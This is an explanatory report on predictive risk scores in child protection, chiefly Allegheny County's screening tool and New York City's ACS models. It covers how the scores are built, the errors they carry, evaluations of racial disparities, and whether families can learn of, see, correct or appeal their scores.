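# Contesting Child-Protection Risk Scores: What Families and Former Children in the System Can See, Correct and Appeal

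## Risk scores in child protection and what contesting one involves

Child-protection agencies take calls from teachers, doctors, relatives and neighbours who suspect that a child is being abused or neglected. Since 2016 some agencies have run a predictive risk model on those calls. The model is a statistical formula, fitted to past cases, that estimates how likely a future event is for a given child, most often entry into foster care. Staff see a risk score, which runs from 1 to 20 in the best-known system, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used that tool since August 2016. Agencies in New York City, Colorado, California and Denmark have used or tried other models.

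A high score can lead an agency to investigate a family, and some investigations end with a judge taking the child from the home. Contestability is a scored person's practical ability to learn of a score, inspect it, dispute it before someone who can change the outcome, and obtain a remedy. A scored person is anyone whose records are used to produce the score, including parents and siblings as well as the child.

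### From a report to a court order

Each US state has its own child-protection law. The Children's Bureau's *How the Child Welfare System Works* (2020), a factsheet from the federal agency in charge of child-welfare programmes, describes what the state systems have in common.

A case starts with a report, an allegation to the agency that a child is abused, neglected or at risk. Anyone can make one, even anonymously, though most come from people required by state law to report. A hotline worker or supervisor then screens the report in, which leads to an investigation, or screens it out because the caller gave too little information or described something outside the state's definition of abuse or neglect. Agencies received 4.365 million reports in fiscal 2024 and screened in 47.1 percent of them, according to Child Welfare Monitor's *Child Maltreatment 2024* (2026), a commentary on the federal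 statistics. The family usually has no part in screening and may not know it happened.

After an agency screens in a report, a caseworker makes contact within hours or days. The caseworker may talk to the parents, the child (sometimes alone) and the child's doctor and teachers, and the agency can move a child who seems to be in immediate danger. At the end of the investigation, the investigator finds the report founded or unfounded. A report is founded if the investigator concludes that abuse or neglect occurred. This can put a parent's name on a state registry, which some employers check before hiring people to work with children. A report is unfounded if there is too little evidence or the conduct does not meet the legal definition. Investigators identified 532,228 children as victims in fiscal 2024.

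The agency's next step depends largely on its view of future risk. It may close the case, refer the family to voluntary help such as parenting classes or drug treatment, or go to court. A judge can order the parents to accept services, or order the child's removal to relatives or foster care, and must then hold a hearing on the child's long-term future within twelve months. The Congressional Research Service's *Child Welfare* (2026) reports that about 175,000 children entered foster care in fiscal 2025. Court is the first stage with an independent decision-maker, but a case may get there months after the screening decision. In Allegheny, the parents, the child and the county all have lawyers in court.

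Agencies have put scores at almost every point along this path, and some before it begins. *AI Mismatches* (2025) describes Allegheny's second model, Hello Baby, which sorts the families of newborns into three tiers of voluntary support. *Three Roads to Rome?* (Jørgensen, Webb and colleagues, 2021) traces two more ambitious projects. A New Zealand study would have scored every newborn, but a minister halted it in 2014. A model in the Danish municipality of Gladsaxe, intended to find vulnerable children in linked data, stalled over legal doubts. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool is used at screening, and the county withholds its score from investigators and courts. Los Angeles County was piloting a model for use during investigations when *An algorithm that screens for child neglect raises concerns* (Ho and Burke, 2022) surveyed such tools for the Associated Press. New York City also uses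 a model at this stage, to select open investigations for extra review. Oregon explored models for the later decisions of whether and where to place a child in foster care, and when to send the child home. Amsterdam used a score outside this path, to help choose young people for a city list that brings close supervision.

### How a model differs from a checklist

Most American agencies that formally assess risk use a form that a caseworker fills in. About two thirds of states use a version of one such form, Structured Decision Making, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), which runs the Allegheny tool. The worker answers a short set of questions about the family, and the answers add up to a risk level. A predictive risk model instead uses records that agencies already hold. The first version of the Allegheny tool used more than 100 factors for each child,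 and Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) reports 21 linked data sources, including publicly funded mental health and addiction services and bookings at the county jail.

Both checklists and predictive models can be based on statistics. Specialists call a tool "actuarial" if it relies on associations in data between risk factors and an outcome, as *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) explains. Some checklists meet this definition. For a parent, the two kinds of tool differ in who supplied the facts. A checklist is answered by a caseworker the parent may have met recently, while a model may use information that a clinic or jail recorded years earlier for a purpose unrelated to children.

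The county argues that checklists are too short, leave room for subjective answers and are prone to mistakes when people fill them in. It cites a Californian test that compared the 7 percent of children a model ranked highest with an equal-sized group ranked highest by Structured Decision Making, a checklist. In the model's group, 74.9 percent went into foster care, against 50.3 percent in the checklist's group. The gap is large, but models of the Allegheny type are trained to predict placement, and the lead researcher, Emily Putnam-Hornstein, had helped to build the Allegheny tool.

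*The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that some tools treat a family's cooperativeness with caseworkers as a predictor of maltreatment. A parent who disputes the agency's account may therefore receive a worse rating.

### What the number means

Agencies cannot measure harm to children directly because much of it never comes to light. Developers therefore train a model on a proxy outcome, a recorded event that stands in for harm. In Allegheny, that event is a child's removal from home within two years. The Department of Human Services defended this choice in 2019, arguing that removal is reasonably independent of the agency because a judge decides on it after hearing lawyers for every side. It also reported that 0.65 percent of children with the top score had a hospital visit for self-inflicted injury or suicide,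 against 0.03 percent of those with the lowest score. The proxy therefore tracks one kind of real harm, but a removal still begins with the agency's own decisions to investigate and go to court.

Allegheny County has described its risk score in two different ways. As of October 2026, its public web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". The county's 2024 research summary describes it as the probability that a judge will order the child's removal. A parent who has read only the web page would not know that the score is meant to predict removal, and so would not know what to dispute.

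*Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) describes a 2019–2020 audit of a national child alert system in an unnamed Latin American country. The model combined 280 variables from seven administrative sources on 3.9 million children. Its output was labelled as a child's vulnerability, but the model estimated how close the child was to a particular administrative intervention. It predicted high risk for children with national citizenship at 1.62 times the rate for foreign children. Many migrant children in the country lack the identity number that would put them in the data.

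The score that staff see is usually a rank. The model computes a probability for each child, and software converts it into a place on a scale by comparing it with past cases. In Allegheny County, a 20 puts a child in the top band, but a 10 does not mean half the risk of a 20. In the county's historical data, half of a group of children whom the model ranked as highest risk entered foster care within two years of a screen-in, compared with 1 percent of the lowest-risk cases.

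Developers usually report a model's accuracy as an AUC, the chance that it ranks a random case with the outcome above a random case without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The Allegheny model had an AUC of 0.70 at its launch, so given one child who later entered care and one who did not, it scored the first child higher seven times in ten. The county had revised the AUC down to that figure because of a problem with how the researchers had split their data.

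The share of high scores that are false alarms depends partly on how rare the outcome is, so it cannot be calculated from the AUC alone. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 investigated children will enter care. A model with an AUC near 0.70 might flag 45 of those 100 and 180 of the other 900, so four in five of the flagged children would never enter care.

### Who is scored

The model scores every child in the household, even when the caller is worried about only one. In Allegheny that includes any child the call screener adds to the case, whether or not the caller described that child as a victim. Staff then see the highest score. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment with a similar tool, reproduces a display showing scores of 16, 15 and 17 for three children, with the 17 in the prominent position.

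Each child's score also draws on records about other people. The Latin American model had variables for the mother, the father, the siblings and the rest of the household. A father's jail booking or an older sister's earlier report can therefore raise the score of a child who has never been reported before, and correcting the child's own file may leave the score unchanged. Families with no history mostly get no score. As of April 2017, about 10 percent of reports in Allegheny produced none, because the county held only details such as age and address for everyone in the case.

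### Five steps and three targets

Writers on automated decisions treat the ability to contest them as a right in itself. *Contestable Black Boxes* (2020) adds that this right depends on transparency, because people must know about an automated decision and their right to challenge it before they can do so. Article 22(3) of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to contest decisions based solely on automated processing. The word "solely" matters in child protection because a supervisor normally makes the decision after seeing the score. In the United States, scholars have argued on due process grounds that people affected by predictive algorithms should have rights like those of a party in court. Neither the GDPR nor the due process argument gives agencies much of a procedure to follow. According to *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), ethical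 guidelines do not set out what the process should look like either, even though Australia's framework makes contestability a core principle. It is also unclear whether complaint procedures for human decisions suit algorithmic ones.

In practice the process breaks down into notice, access, correction, challenge and remedy. An invented family shows what each involves.

Dana Marlow lives with her daughter Ruth, who is 13, and her son Eli, who is 5. Nine years ago the county removed a baby from another woman with the same name and year of birth, and a matching program later joined the two women's records. Now Ruth's school calls the hotline about her absences. The model scores both children, counts the other woman's history as Dana's and shows the call screener an 18. Without that history, the score would have been 9. The supervisor screens the report in, and a caseworker interviews Ruth at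 school and looks through the kitchen cupboards. Nobody who handles the case after the mistaken match is careless, and the investigation finds the report unfounded.

Notice means that Dana learns a score played a part. Without it she will assume that the absences alone brought the caseworker to her door. Access means that she can see the score and the records behind it. She needs the records because she would recognise the mistake only on reading an entry about a baby she never had. Correction means that the agency removes the stranger's report from her file. A challenge takes the matter to someone who can change the outcome, and the remedy is whatever that person can grant, such as a new screening decision, deletion of the caseworker's notes, or perhaps money. Allegheny's scores change when the underlying data change, but the county keeps old scores for quality assurance. Under that rule,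 correction alone would lower Dana's next score but leave the 18 and the investigation it helped to start on file.

Dana also has to know whether she is contesting the input records, the model or the decision itself. She would dispute the records with whoever holds them, which may be a jail or a clinic rather than the child-protection agency. If she contests the model, she might argue that a removal nine years ago has no bearing on a teenager's attendance, or that unfounded reports should carry no weight (in 2019 Allegheny's model counted earlier reports whether or not investigators had supported them). Such a complaint concerns every scored family, and only the officials who approve the design, or a court or legislature above them, can act on it. If she contests the decision, she could argue that missed school days did not justify an investigation, and she might win that point without anyone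 mentioning a score.

Record errors can also lower a score. Allegheny's matching program misses some duplicate identities, so a score can leave out history recorded under a person's second identity number. A family whose score is too low has no reason to complain, which is one reason complaints alone cannot keep a system accurate.

Contestability overlaps with explainability, which is how well people can understand how a model reached its score. Dana would need an explanation to challenge the model, but not to point out that the baby was someone else's. Even staff may lack an explanation. The county's 2024 summary cites interviews in which Allegheny's call screeners did not know which data went into the score or how the model weighted them.

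Human oversight is a different safeguard because staff exercise it and the family has no part in it. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Wildeman (2026) used transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they ignored middling scores, paid attention to extreme ones and seldom changed a decision to match. The caseworkers attributed their disagreements with the algorithm to its reliance on history and lack of context. Such scepticism might have spared Dana an investigation, but it would not have exposed the misfiled report, which looks like any other in her file.

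Statistical fairness measures compare groups. The county cites research in which the gap between the screen-in rates of Black and white children in the highest-risk reports fell from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points after the county began using the tool. Even if a model closed that gap entirely, its score for the Marlows could still be wrong.

According to an American Civil Liberties Union count cited by Ho and Burke, at least 11 American child-welfare agencies had deployed algorithmic tools by 2022, and agencies in at least 26 states and Washington, D.C., had considered them. The main deployments in the United States and Europe are listed below.

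| Place | Tool | Point of use | Years and latest dated status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allegheny County, Pennsylvania | Allegheny Family Screening Tool | Screening | Since August 2016; in use in October 2026, per Allegheny County |
| Allegheny County, Pennsylvania | Hello Baby | Support for families of newborns | In operation in 2025, per *AI Mismatches* |
| New York City | Severe-harm model | Extra review of open investigations | Since the late 2010s; in use in 2025 |
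| Los Angeles County, California | Complex-risk model | Investigation | Pilot in 2022; in use in April 2024, per Allegheny County Department of Human Services |
| Larimer County, Colorado | Model on Allegheny's pattern | Screening | In testing in 2022; in use in April 2024, per Allegheny County Department of Human Services |
| Douglas and Arapahoe counties, Colorado | Similar models | Screening | In use in April 2024, per Allegheny County Department of Human Services |
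| Oregon | Statewide screening tool | Screening | 2018 to 2022; dropped |
| Danish municipalities | Decision Support, a 1 to 10 score | Screening | In development in 2021, per Jørgensen and colleagues; since ended |
| Hackney, London | Model from the company Xantura | Early identification of children at risk | Dropped by 2019, per Jørgensen and colleagues |

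## How the Allegheny score is calculated and used

State staff in Pennsylvania sort every report before a county sees it. The county must investigate any report that meets the state's legal definition of abuse, which covers physical and sexual abuse. It can choose whether to investigate the rest, called general protective services reports, which mostly concern neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool scores both kinds, but the score can affect the decision only on general reports. In 2017, 11,751 of the 15,768 reports the county received were general reports.

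### From a phone call to a number

The call screener reviews the details with the person who made the report, adds anyone else who lives in the household, and looks up every name in the Data Warehouse, the county's linked database. One click then produces the score. Staff must run the tool before they finalise a screening decision. A supervisor makes that decision on the screener's recommendation. A typical report takes 30 to 60 minutes.

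Staff could see the same records before August 2016. The county expected screeners to review a family's history but gave them little guidance on how to weigh it and could not check whether they had looked at it (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026, *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*). When the developers ran their model on reports from that period, they found that staff had investigated 48 percent of the lowest-risk cases and screened out a quarter of the highest-risk ones.

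The first version's 21 sources included child-welfare files, juvenile probation and public benefits, as well as jail bookings and publicly funded treatment. The software looks up everyone on the report, including any adult the caller accuses, and turns their records into variables, such as whether a person has been in jail. The developers set each variable's weight by fitting the model to past cases. The first version used logistic regression, which adds the weighted variables into a total, z, and converts z into a probability with the formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

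An invented example shows how much one record can change the probability. A child's total of −2.2 gives a probability of 10 percent. If an adult in the home has a jail booking with a weight of 0.7, the total rises to −1.5 and the probability to 18 percent. Someone else's booking has the same effect if it is recorded in the adult's file.

The score is the number of the band that contains that probability. Each of the 20 bands covers 5 percent of past cases, so a score of 20 means the probability is in the top 5 percent.

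### One household, two scores

A teacher reports that an eight-year-old boy often comes to school hungry. He lives with his mother and his 14-year-old brother, who has a juvenile probation record. The tool gives the boy a 12 and his brother a 16, and the call screener sees the 16.

That number changes what happens to both of them. Under the rules that the Allegheny County Department of Human Services described in April 2024, the software defaults to "screen out" if no score on the report is above 12 and every child is at least 7. If the boy were an only child with the same score, the default would be no investigation. With his brother in the house, there is no default, and the supervisor sees a 16 when making the decision. If the supervisor screens the report in, a caseworker visits the whole household. The brother's records may also have contributed to the boy's own score of 12.

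The mother would have to know that the score came from her older son before she could dispute it, but the county shows scores only to screening staff.

Because each report is given the highest score of any child named on it, larger families are more likely to get a high score. Scores of 18 to 20 cover 15 percent of children's records by design, but 24 percent of reports met the county's current style of high-risk rule when it was introduced. Taking the highest score probably explains much of the difference, since the average general report names more than two children.

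### Three versions

The developers built the first version, a pair of logistic regressions, from nearly 77,000 reports made between 2010 and 2014. One estimated the chance that a child would be placed in foster care within two years if the county investigated. The other estimated the chance of a new report within two years if the county did not. Each child therefore had two scores, and staff saw the highest score among all the children. If the highest scores were 12 for removal and 15 for a new report, staff would see 15, so a family could get a high score because the model predicted another report.

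Allegheny County dropped the second regression, which predicted reports, in November 2018. Custody disputes could produce high scores because relatives call repeatedly about the same issue. Black children were also most over-represented at the reporting stage, so a model that predicted reports would tend to reproduce the imbalance. Screeners had found its high scores less convincing than the removal model's, and a comparison with hospital records suggested that it added nothing to that model.

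The second version used LASSO, a form of regression that removes weak variables by giving them a weight of zero, and kept 126 of 451 candidates. The county added birth records and, at the screeners' request, the current allegation. It removed public benefits and most mental health and addiction variables because agencies had changed how they recorded them. For mental health and addiction services, it kept only whether a person had ever used one and how many days had passed since the last use.

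It is hard to tell from a list of variables which ones count against a family. In the first version of the score, receiving public benefits was associated with a lower score for 45 percent of families. Whether a service raised or lowered the score depended on who had received it, its type, how long it lasted and how recent it was.

The second version also built two defaults, called protocols, into the software. The high-risk protocol defaults to investigating a report, and a supervisor who disagrees must give a written reason. The low-risk protocol defaults to screening the report out, but staff can investigate without a supervisor's approval. Staff can therefore depart from the default more easily when they want to investigate. Under both protocols a message replaces the number, so staff do not see whether a high-risk family scored 18 or 20.

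| Version | In use | What it predicts | Default to investigate | Default to screen out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | August 2016 to November 2018 | Removal within two years; a new report within two years | Removal score of 18 or more | None |
| 2 | From November 2018 | Removal within two years | Score of 18 or more, with a child under 16 | All scores under 11, every child 12 or older |
| 3 | From July 2019 | Removal within two years | Score of 18 or more, with a child under 16 | From October 2019: all scores 12 or lower, every child 7 or older |

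The April 2024 thresholds match the last row. The county's 2019 documentation defines the high-risk rule as covering children "age 16 years or younger", but shows an on-screen message that reads "Under Age 16".

In the invented case of Dana Marlow, who has five-year-old Eli at home, the mistaken score of 18 would put her report in the high-risk protocol. Her correct score of 9 would appear only as a number, with no default decision, because Eli is too young for the low-risk protocol.

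In 2019 the county considered letting managers use the score to decide how fast to respond and how to staff an investigation. It also considered replacing the risk assessment that the state requires with the score. As of April 2024 investigators still did not see the score.

### Where errors enter

Missing and duplicate identity numbers caused two early faults, which the county corrected in November 2016. Separately, the matching program misses some duplicates.

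Records can also be missing when a call comes in. The developers had worked with complete historical files, but during a live call some data are still in temporary tables. Allegheny County Department of Human Services found that programmers had set some variables to read from the final tables, which did not yet contain the entries. Separately, the warehouse covers publicly funded treatment, so a parent whose private insurer paid for the same therapy may have no record of it there.

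The first version of the tool had problems with stale data. Mental health providers had changed how they defined and grouped diagnoses, so some variables became much more or less common than in the data used to set the weights. No automatic check caught this, and analysts had to find it by hand. Screeners also said the tool could not account for a family whose situation was improving, for example because it was getting help.

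The county also struggled to trace its own errors. The initial design had about 1,000 variables, many of them near-copies, and each ran on its own script. When staff found a mistake in a calculation, they had to correct every affected script separately. The software did not save enough intermediate steps for staff to trace a value back to its source easily, so investigating a possible error took a long time. If a parent had asked why a variable had a certain value, the county's own analysts would have found it hard to answer. The county says it applied these lessons when designing newer variables, such as those from birth records.

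During the first year, a software fault showed screeners some wrong scores. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, the fault affected a small fraction of reports, and the displayed score was usually close to the right one.

Unsupported earlier reports remain inputs to the score until the county expunges them. The county argues that they help predict removal, and it kept only variables with significant predictive power. But its reasons for no longer predicting new reports also apply to using old ones as inputs. An angry ex-partner who calls five times adds five reports to the file, and if Black families are reported more often, they also accumulate more history.

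The proxy outcome adds another kind of error, which correcting a family's file cannot remove. The developers of the second version had 82,211 records, each pairing one child with one report, but they trained and tested the model on only the 45,801 whose reports the county had investigated. The model therefore estimates what happens after an investigation, and it was built only from the records of families whom earlier screeners chose to investigate. If those screeners and the courts treated some families more harshly than others, the model's weights can carry that difference into new scores.

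To test whether the score tracks harm as well as official action, the developers linked reports to records from the children's hospital in Pittsburgh. Children in the high-risk group had 1.73 times the odds of a hospital visit for injury. The link was weaker for Black children, at 1.41, than for other children, at 1.89. The developers also checked cancer visits, which a score for abuse should not predict, and found no strong relationship across all children. Among non-Black children, however, the high-risk group had 1.68 times the odds of a cancer visit, a statistically significant result and nearly as high as the figure for injury. For those children, the score may partly identify families who use the hospital more or are in poorer health generally, so the injury result is weaker evidence that the score tracks harm.

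### The accuracy figure

The developers first reported an AUC of between 0.77 and 0.78 for the first version. They had split their data into one set for fitting the model and another for testing it, and made sure that no child appeared in both, but they had not kept siblings together in the same set. Siblings share parents, and therefore much of the data behind their scores, so the model was partly tested on families whose data had been used to fit it. The corrected AUC is about 0.70. The error inflated the accuracy that the county had claimed but did not change any family's score.

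For the second version, the developers kept all the children on a report in the same set, and the AUC was 0.76. It was 0.74 for Black children and 0.77 for the others, so the model ranked Black children slightly less accurately.

The county left race out of the variables because including it did not improve accuracy, but acknowledged that other variables, such as criminal justice history, are correlated with race. Through 2017, 47 percent of Black children scored 15 or higher, compared with 39 percent of white children.

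### The Stanford evaluations

The county paid Stanford University $310,000 to evaluate the first version of the tool, out of about $1.19 million for the whole project. The county decided against a randomised trial, mainly for practical reasons, so *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019) compared about 31,000 children reported between January 2015 and July 2016, before the tool was in use, with about 34,000 reported between December 2016 and May 2018. The evaluation adjusted for differences between the two groups and for trends over time.

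The main measure was the accuracy of screening. A decision to investigate counted as accurate if the county then opened a case, or if it received another report on the family within 60 days. A decision to screen out counted as accurate if no new report came within two months. Investigators could not see the score, so it could not directly influence whether they opened a case. The measure still depends on the county's own judgement of which families need intervention, and on new reports from neighbours and teachers to show when screeners had missed something.

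The share of children investigated did not rise, and a larger share of those investigated met the test of accuracy. Decisions to screen out did not improve. New reports became slightly more common among children aged 4 to 6, which the county attributed to a separate change in its rules on home visits. Among the 11 screeners with enough cases to compare, the evaluators found no sign that individuals had become more consistent, though with so few screeners they could have detected only a very large change.

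The county emphasised that the gap in case openings between Black and white children had narrowed. Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare* (2023) gives a less favourable account of the same evaluation, noting that part of the gain in accuracy faded with time and that there were no "large or consistent" differences in outcomes across racial groups.

Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2023), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County*, studied the same question with the later model. They compared the same pre-tool period with about 20,000 children reported from late October 2019, and followed them for 180 days. They also looked at abuse reports, which the county investigates regardless of score, to see what had changed for reasons other than the tool.

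General reports became about 2 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation, and reports in the high-risk protocol accounted for nearly all of the increase. After an investigation, the chance that the county opened a case fell by 8 percentage points, whereas the first evaluation had found an increase. The chance also fell for abuse reports, so some of the drop probably has nothing to do with the tool, and the county now describes the effect on case openings as inconclusive.

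Removals within 180 days fell by 2.7 points after an investigated general report and by 1.5 points after an abuse report. Only the 1.2-point difference might be due to the tool, but the evaluators did not claim that, because the county had changed other policies along with the model and they could not fully separate the effects. The two periods were also more than three years apart. The pandemic then closed schools and disrupted social services, and the evaluators wrote that it was very difficult to know what would have happened without it.

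The evaluators concluded that racial differences had generally narrowed but not disappeared, and that some had widened. According to the county's 2024 summary, the evaluation found a 100 percent reduction in the racial gap in removals.

### The study of racial disparities

Rittenhouse and colleagues used a longer series of 79,725 general reports from January 2010 to September 2019, ending before the pandemic. They classed a report as Black if it named at least one Black child, and asked whether the difference between Black and white reports changed when the county introduced the tool. The method assumes that the difference would otherwise have followed its earlier trend. They calculated scores from the tool's third version for reports going back to 2013, so that they could compare families with similar scores in both periods.

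Before the tool, staff were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report about a Black family than one about a white family. After it was introduced, that gap shrank by 3.3 points overall and by 3.1 points, or 48 percent, among families with the same score. The largest reduction was for scores of 18 to 20, where the gap fell by 6 points, or 65 percent. The study attributes much of this reduction to the default in the high-risk protocol. The overall gap fell sharply in 2016 and then rebounded, but the reduction among the highest scores lasted.

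These figures replace the county's more striking claim that the gap for the highest-risk reports fell from 10.6 to 1.8 points. That claim comes from a draft, *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2023), which covered reports up to the end of 2020 and looked only at scores of 19 and 20. The draft also found that the gap in case openings had nearly closed, largely because the white families the county investigated now had more serious cases. The published article leaves out this result.

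For removals, the authors could use abuse reports as a comparison. They estimate that the tool cut the gap in removals within three months by 1.7 points, or 48 percent. The estimate is significant only at the 10 percent level, which is weak evidence by the usual standards.

A smaller gap could mean only that staff now make the same mistakes about everyone, so the study also counted errors. It counted a decision to screen out as a mistake if a child on the report entered foster care within six months. Such cases fell from 1.5 to 1.2 percent of white reports and from 3.0 to 2.7 percent of Black ones. It counted an investigation as unnecessary if no child entered care within six months. Overall, these investigations fell slightly for both groups, but they rose among families with the highest scores, such as 18.

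The authors argue that some of these families may have benefited, because an investigation can bring services that prevent a removal. When they instead counted an investigation as unnecessary if it supported no allegation, the number fell at every level of risk. Both measures rely on the system's own decisions. The authors acknowledge that courts sometimes remove children wrongly, but they assume that the tool did not change how often this happens.

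Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan warn against assuming the same results elsewhere, particularly for tools that do not make investigation the default. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan built the Allegheny tool under contract, still work with the county on other projects and disclose interests in the company Social Data Analytics. Rittenhouse did not work on the tool. The American Civil Liberties Union, which did not help build the tool, published a more critical analysis of its effects on Black families.

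## Whether families are told of a score and can see it

Researchers have studied the Allegheny tool using scores from tens of thousands of reports, but the parents named in those reports could not see their own scores. In 2022 Ho and Burke found that the county did not tell families or their lawyers the scores, so they could never be sure what part the tool had played in a case. Oregon and New York City have also kept scores from families. Larimer County in Colorado planned to share them.

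### Allegheny, Oregon and Larimer

Allegheny County shows scores only to its screening staff. In 2019 its Department of Human Services called this a conservative approach and thought it had worked. The department also thought too many high-risk cases were still going without services, and it planned to explore wider use of the scores from that spring. The options it considered included using scores to pick cases for quality review and showing them to investigators' supervisors. All the options would have shown scores to more staff, but none included showing them to families.

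In April 2024, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services described the same rule. As of October 2026, the county explains on its public page how staff use the tool but gives no way for a family to ask for its score.

A parent who knows that someone has reported her can infer that the county has probably scored her, but she cannot find out the score, whether it triggered a default, or which records produced it.

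Robin Frank, a Pittsburgh lawyer who represents parents, told the reporters Ho and Burke that many people do not know the county uses the tool. She argued that families should have a right to everything in their file. Ho and Burke could not identify first-hand any families the tool had flagged for investigation, because family court hearings are closed and the records are sealed. The county has a channel for reporting a score that looks wrong or surprising, but only staff can use it.

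Shortly before Oregon dropped its statewide screening tool in 2022, Ho and Burke found that the state did not share the scores with families either. Larimer County was then testing a tool modelled on Allegheny's and planned to show families their scores if it adopted the tool. Thad Paul, a manager there, called it "unethical not to share the score with families" and said the county wanted to reduce the power imbalance between families and the agency. Larimer did go on to use its tool, but Allegheny's 2024 list of counties with such tools does not cover disclosure, so the plan shows only what Larimer intended in 2022.

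Allegheny lets parents opt out of the model used in Hello Baby, its support programme for families of newborns. The county includes a family unless the parents refuse, so a mother who never hears of the model, or has other things on her mind after a birth, does not get to choose. An opt-out suits an offer of help, but it would not work at the hotline, where parents with something to hide would be the first to refuse. It also lets a parent avoid a score without giving her any right to see one.

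### Six tools in New York City

New York City's Administration for Children's Services (ACS) conducts about 50,000 investigations a year, and its quality assurance unit can review about 3,000 of them while they are open. Since 2018 a model has helped choose which ones. *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (New York City Office of Technology & Innovation, 2026), the city's latest list of such tools, describes the process. Ten days into an investigation, the model estimates for each child the chance that investigators will substantiate an allegation of physical or sexual abuse in the next 24 months. Cases are ranked by the highest estimate for any child involved, and the unit reviews those at the top.

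Even lawyers who worked on these cases did not know which facts about a family the model used. The Markup's *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse* (May 2025) listed many of them, after its reporters obtained an internal audit through a public records request. The model had 279 variables. Some covered the family's history with the agency, including earlier injuries to a child and the number and length of calls about that child. Others covered the mother's age, the number and ages of the siblings, and a carer's physical and mental health. The model also used the family's borough, community district and zoning area. It left out race, but the agency acknowledged that geography might act as a partial proxy for it. Defector's *New York's Use Of AI For Family Policing* (2026) adds other variables, including how the family managed its money and whether a parent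 had been abused as a child.

If the model flags a case, a senior specialist may call an "action meeting" with the investigators. The specialist can tell them to interview relatives and other people who know the family, refer the family to services, or consult the agency's lawyers and clinical experts. The family may therefore face questions the investigators would otherwise have skipped.

ACS does not tell the family, their lawyer or the caseworker that the algorithm flagged the case. Nila Natarajan of Brooklyn Defender Services, which represents parents in family court, told The Markup that nothing in discovery suggested that the agency had used such a tool. Discovery is when each side hands over evidence, so a lawyer who finds no sign of a score there has no score to challenge in court.

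Karlena Hamblin, a mother in Brooklyn, had a good idea why the agency was watching her. She had grown up in foster care, had lost an earlier child to it, and had a history of mental illness. She did not know whether a model had added to the scrutiny and, according to The Markup, probably never would. Summaries she shared of agency meetings also record that she "advocates well for herself and her children" and has support from family and friends. A parent who knew about a high score could offer such evidence against it.

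Families have reason to ask about their scores. The agency's own audit found that severe harm is so rare that the model's predictions about the hundreds of cases it flags are "more likely to be incorrect than correct". It also found that the training data probably contained some bias, because the agency investigates some families disproportionately often. The model still predicted past harm better than the agency's earlier criteria, such as whether a child was under one or a carer had misused drugs or alcohol.

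Marisa Kaufman, a spokesperson for ACS, told The Markup that staff decide on interventions and a machine never does so directly. She also said the agency had not studied how the extra review affects a case, including whether the child is removed, and that a suitable experiment was not feasible. ACS therefore cannot tell parents whether a flag makes removal more likely.

The severe-harm model may not have been the agency's first. An essay published by the Social Science Research Council reports that ACS began using another model in 2017 to assess families in prevention services, which support families to avoid further harm or foster care. The New York City Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2025) lists four ACS tools for 2024, and the list for 2025 has six. Most of the newer tools concern prevention services.

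| Tool | First used | What it estimates | What staff use it for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerated Safety Analysis Protocol | May 2018 | Substantiated physical or sexual abuse within 24 months | Choosing open cases for extra review |
| Prevention Score Card | September 2021 | A founded investigation within 24 months of the start of prevention services | Grouping service providers by the risk level of their families |
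| Housing Prioritization | April 2023 | Whether a family will apply and qualify for a homeless shelter within 12 months | Helping to find families for 100 housing vouchers |
| Caseloads Projection | July 2024 | Caseloads by area over the next 12 months | Assigning staff |
| Service Utilization Model | January 2025 | A founded investigation within 24 months of the end of prevention services | Finding low-risk families and checking how long their services last |
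| Family Team Conference Model | February 2025 | A founded investigation within 24 months, estimated about 100 days into prevention services | Deciding which planning meetings an agency specialist should join |

Five of these tools score children or families, and the sixth only forecasts workloads. Of the five, the Family Team Conference Model involves the most direct contact with parents. ACS meets with the family to discuss whether its services are working, and managers use the model's ranking to decide whether to send a specialist. The city lists "Supporting Family Voice in Decision-Making" as one purpose of these meetings. The city's description doesn't mention telling parents that a score may be the reason a specialist is attending.

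A low score can also hurt a family. If missing records make a family look less likely to need a shelter, the housing model ranks it lower for housing help, though ACS has other ways to find such families.

The city's Local Law 35 of 2021 requires the yearly list, the closest thing to an official notice that parents get. It gives each tool's purpose, the period and size of its training data, and a general description of its inputs. The severe-harm model's inputs are described as "administrative data about prior and current child welfare involvement", such as earlier investigations and time in foster care. A parent reading that would not guess that the model had counted her age, mental health or neighbourhood. Defector argues that the lists lack detailed information about the training data and about how caseworkers use the tools. The first criticism is slightly unfair to the latest list, which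 does give the years and number of records, but it names no variables beyond those general descriptions.

None of the six entries mentions telling families their scores or letting them ask for them. None links to a page with more information, although some other agencies' entries do. The city reports that several of the tools, including the severe-harm model, collect no identifying information, but the severe-harm model keeps the case number. The agency needs that number to find cases for review, and could also use it to look up a score for a parent who asked.

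The published list of 279 variables may also be out of date. The Markup reported that the agency had built the model on cases from 2013 and 2014, while the city's list for 2024 gives April 2014 to April 2016. In 2025 ACS retrained the model on investigations from 2012 to 2022 and extended it to families in a support programme it runs as an alternative to investigation. The entry for the new version does not indicate whether the variables changed. A lawyer who relied on The Markup's account in 2026 might therefore be challenging a version the agency had replaced.

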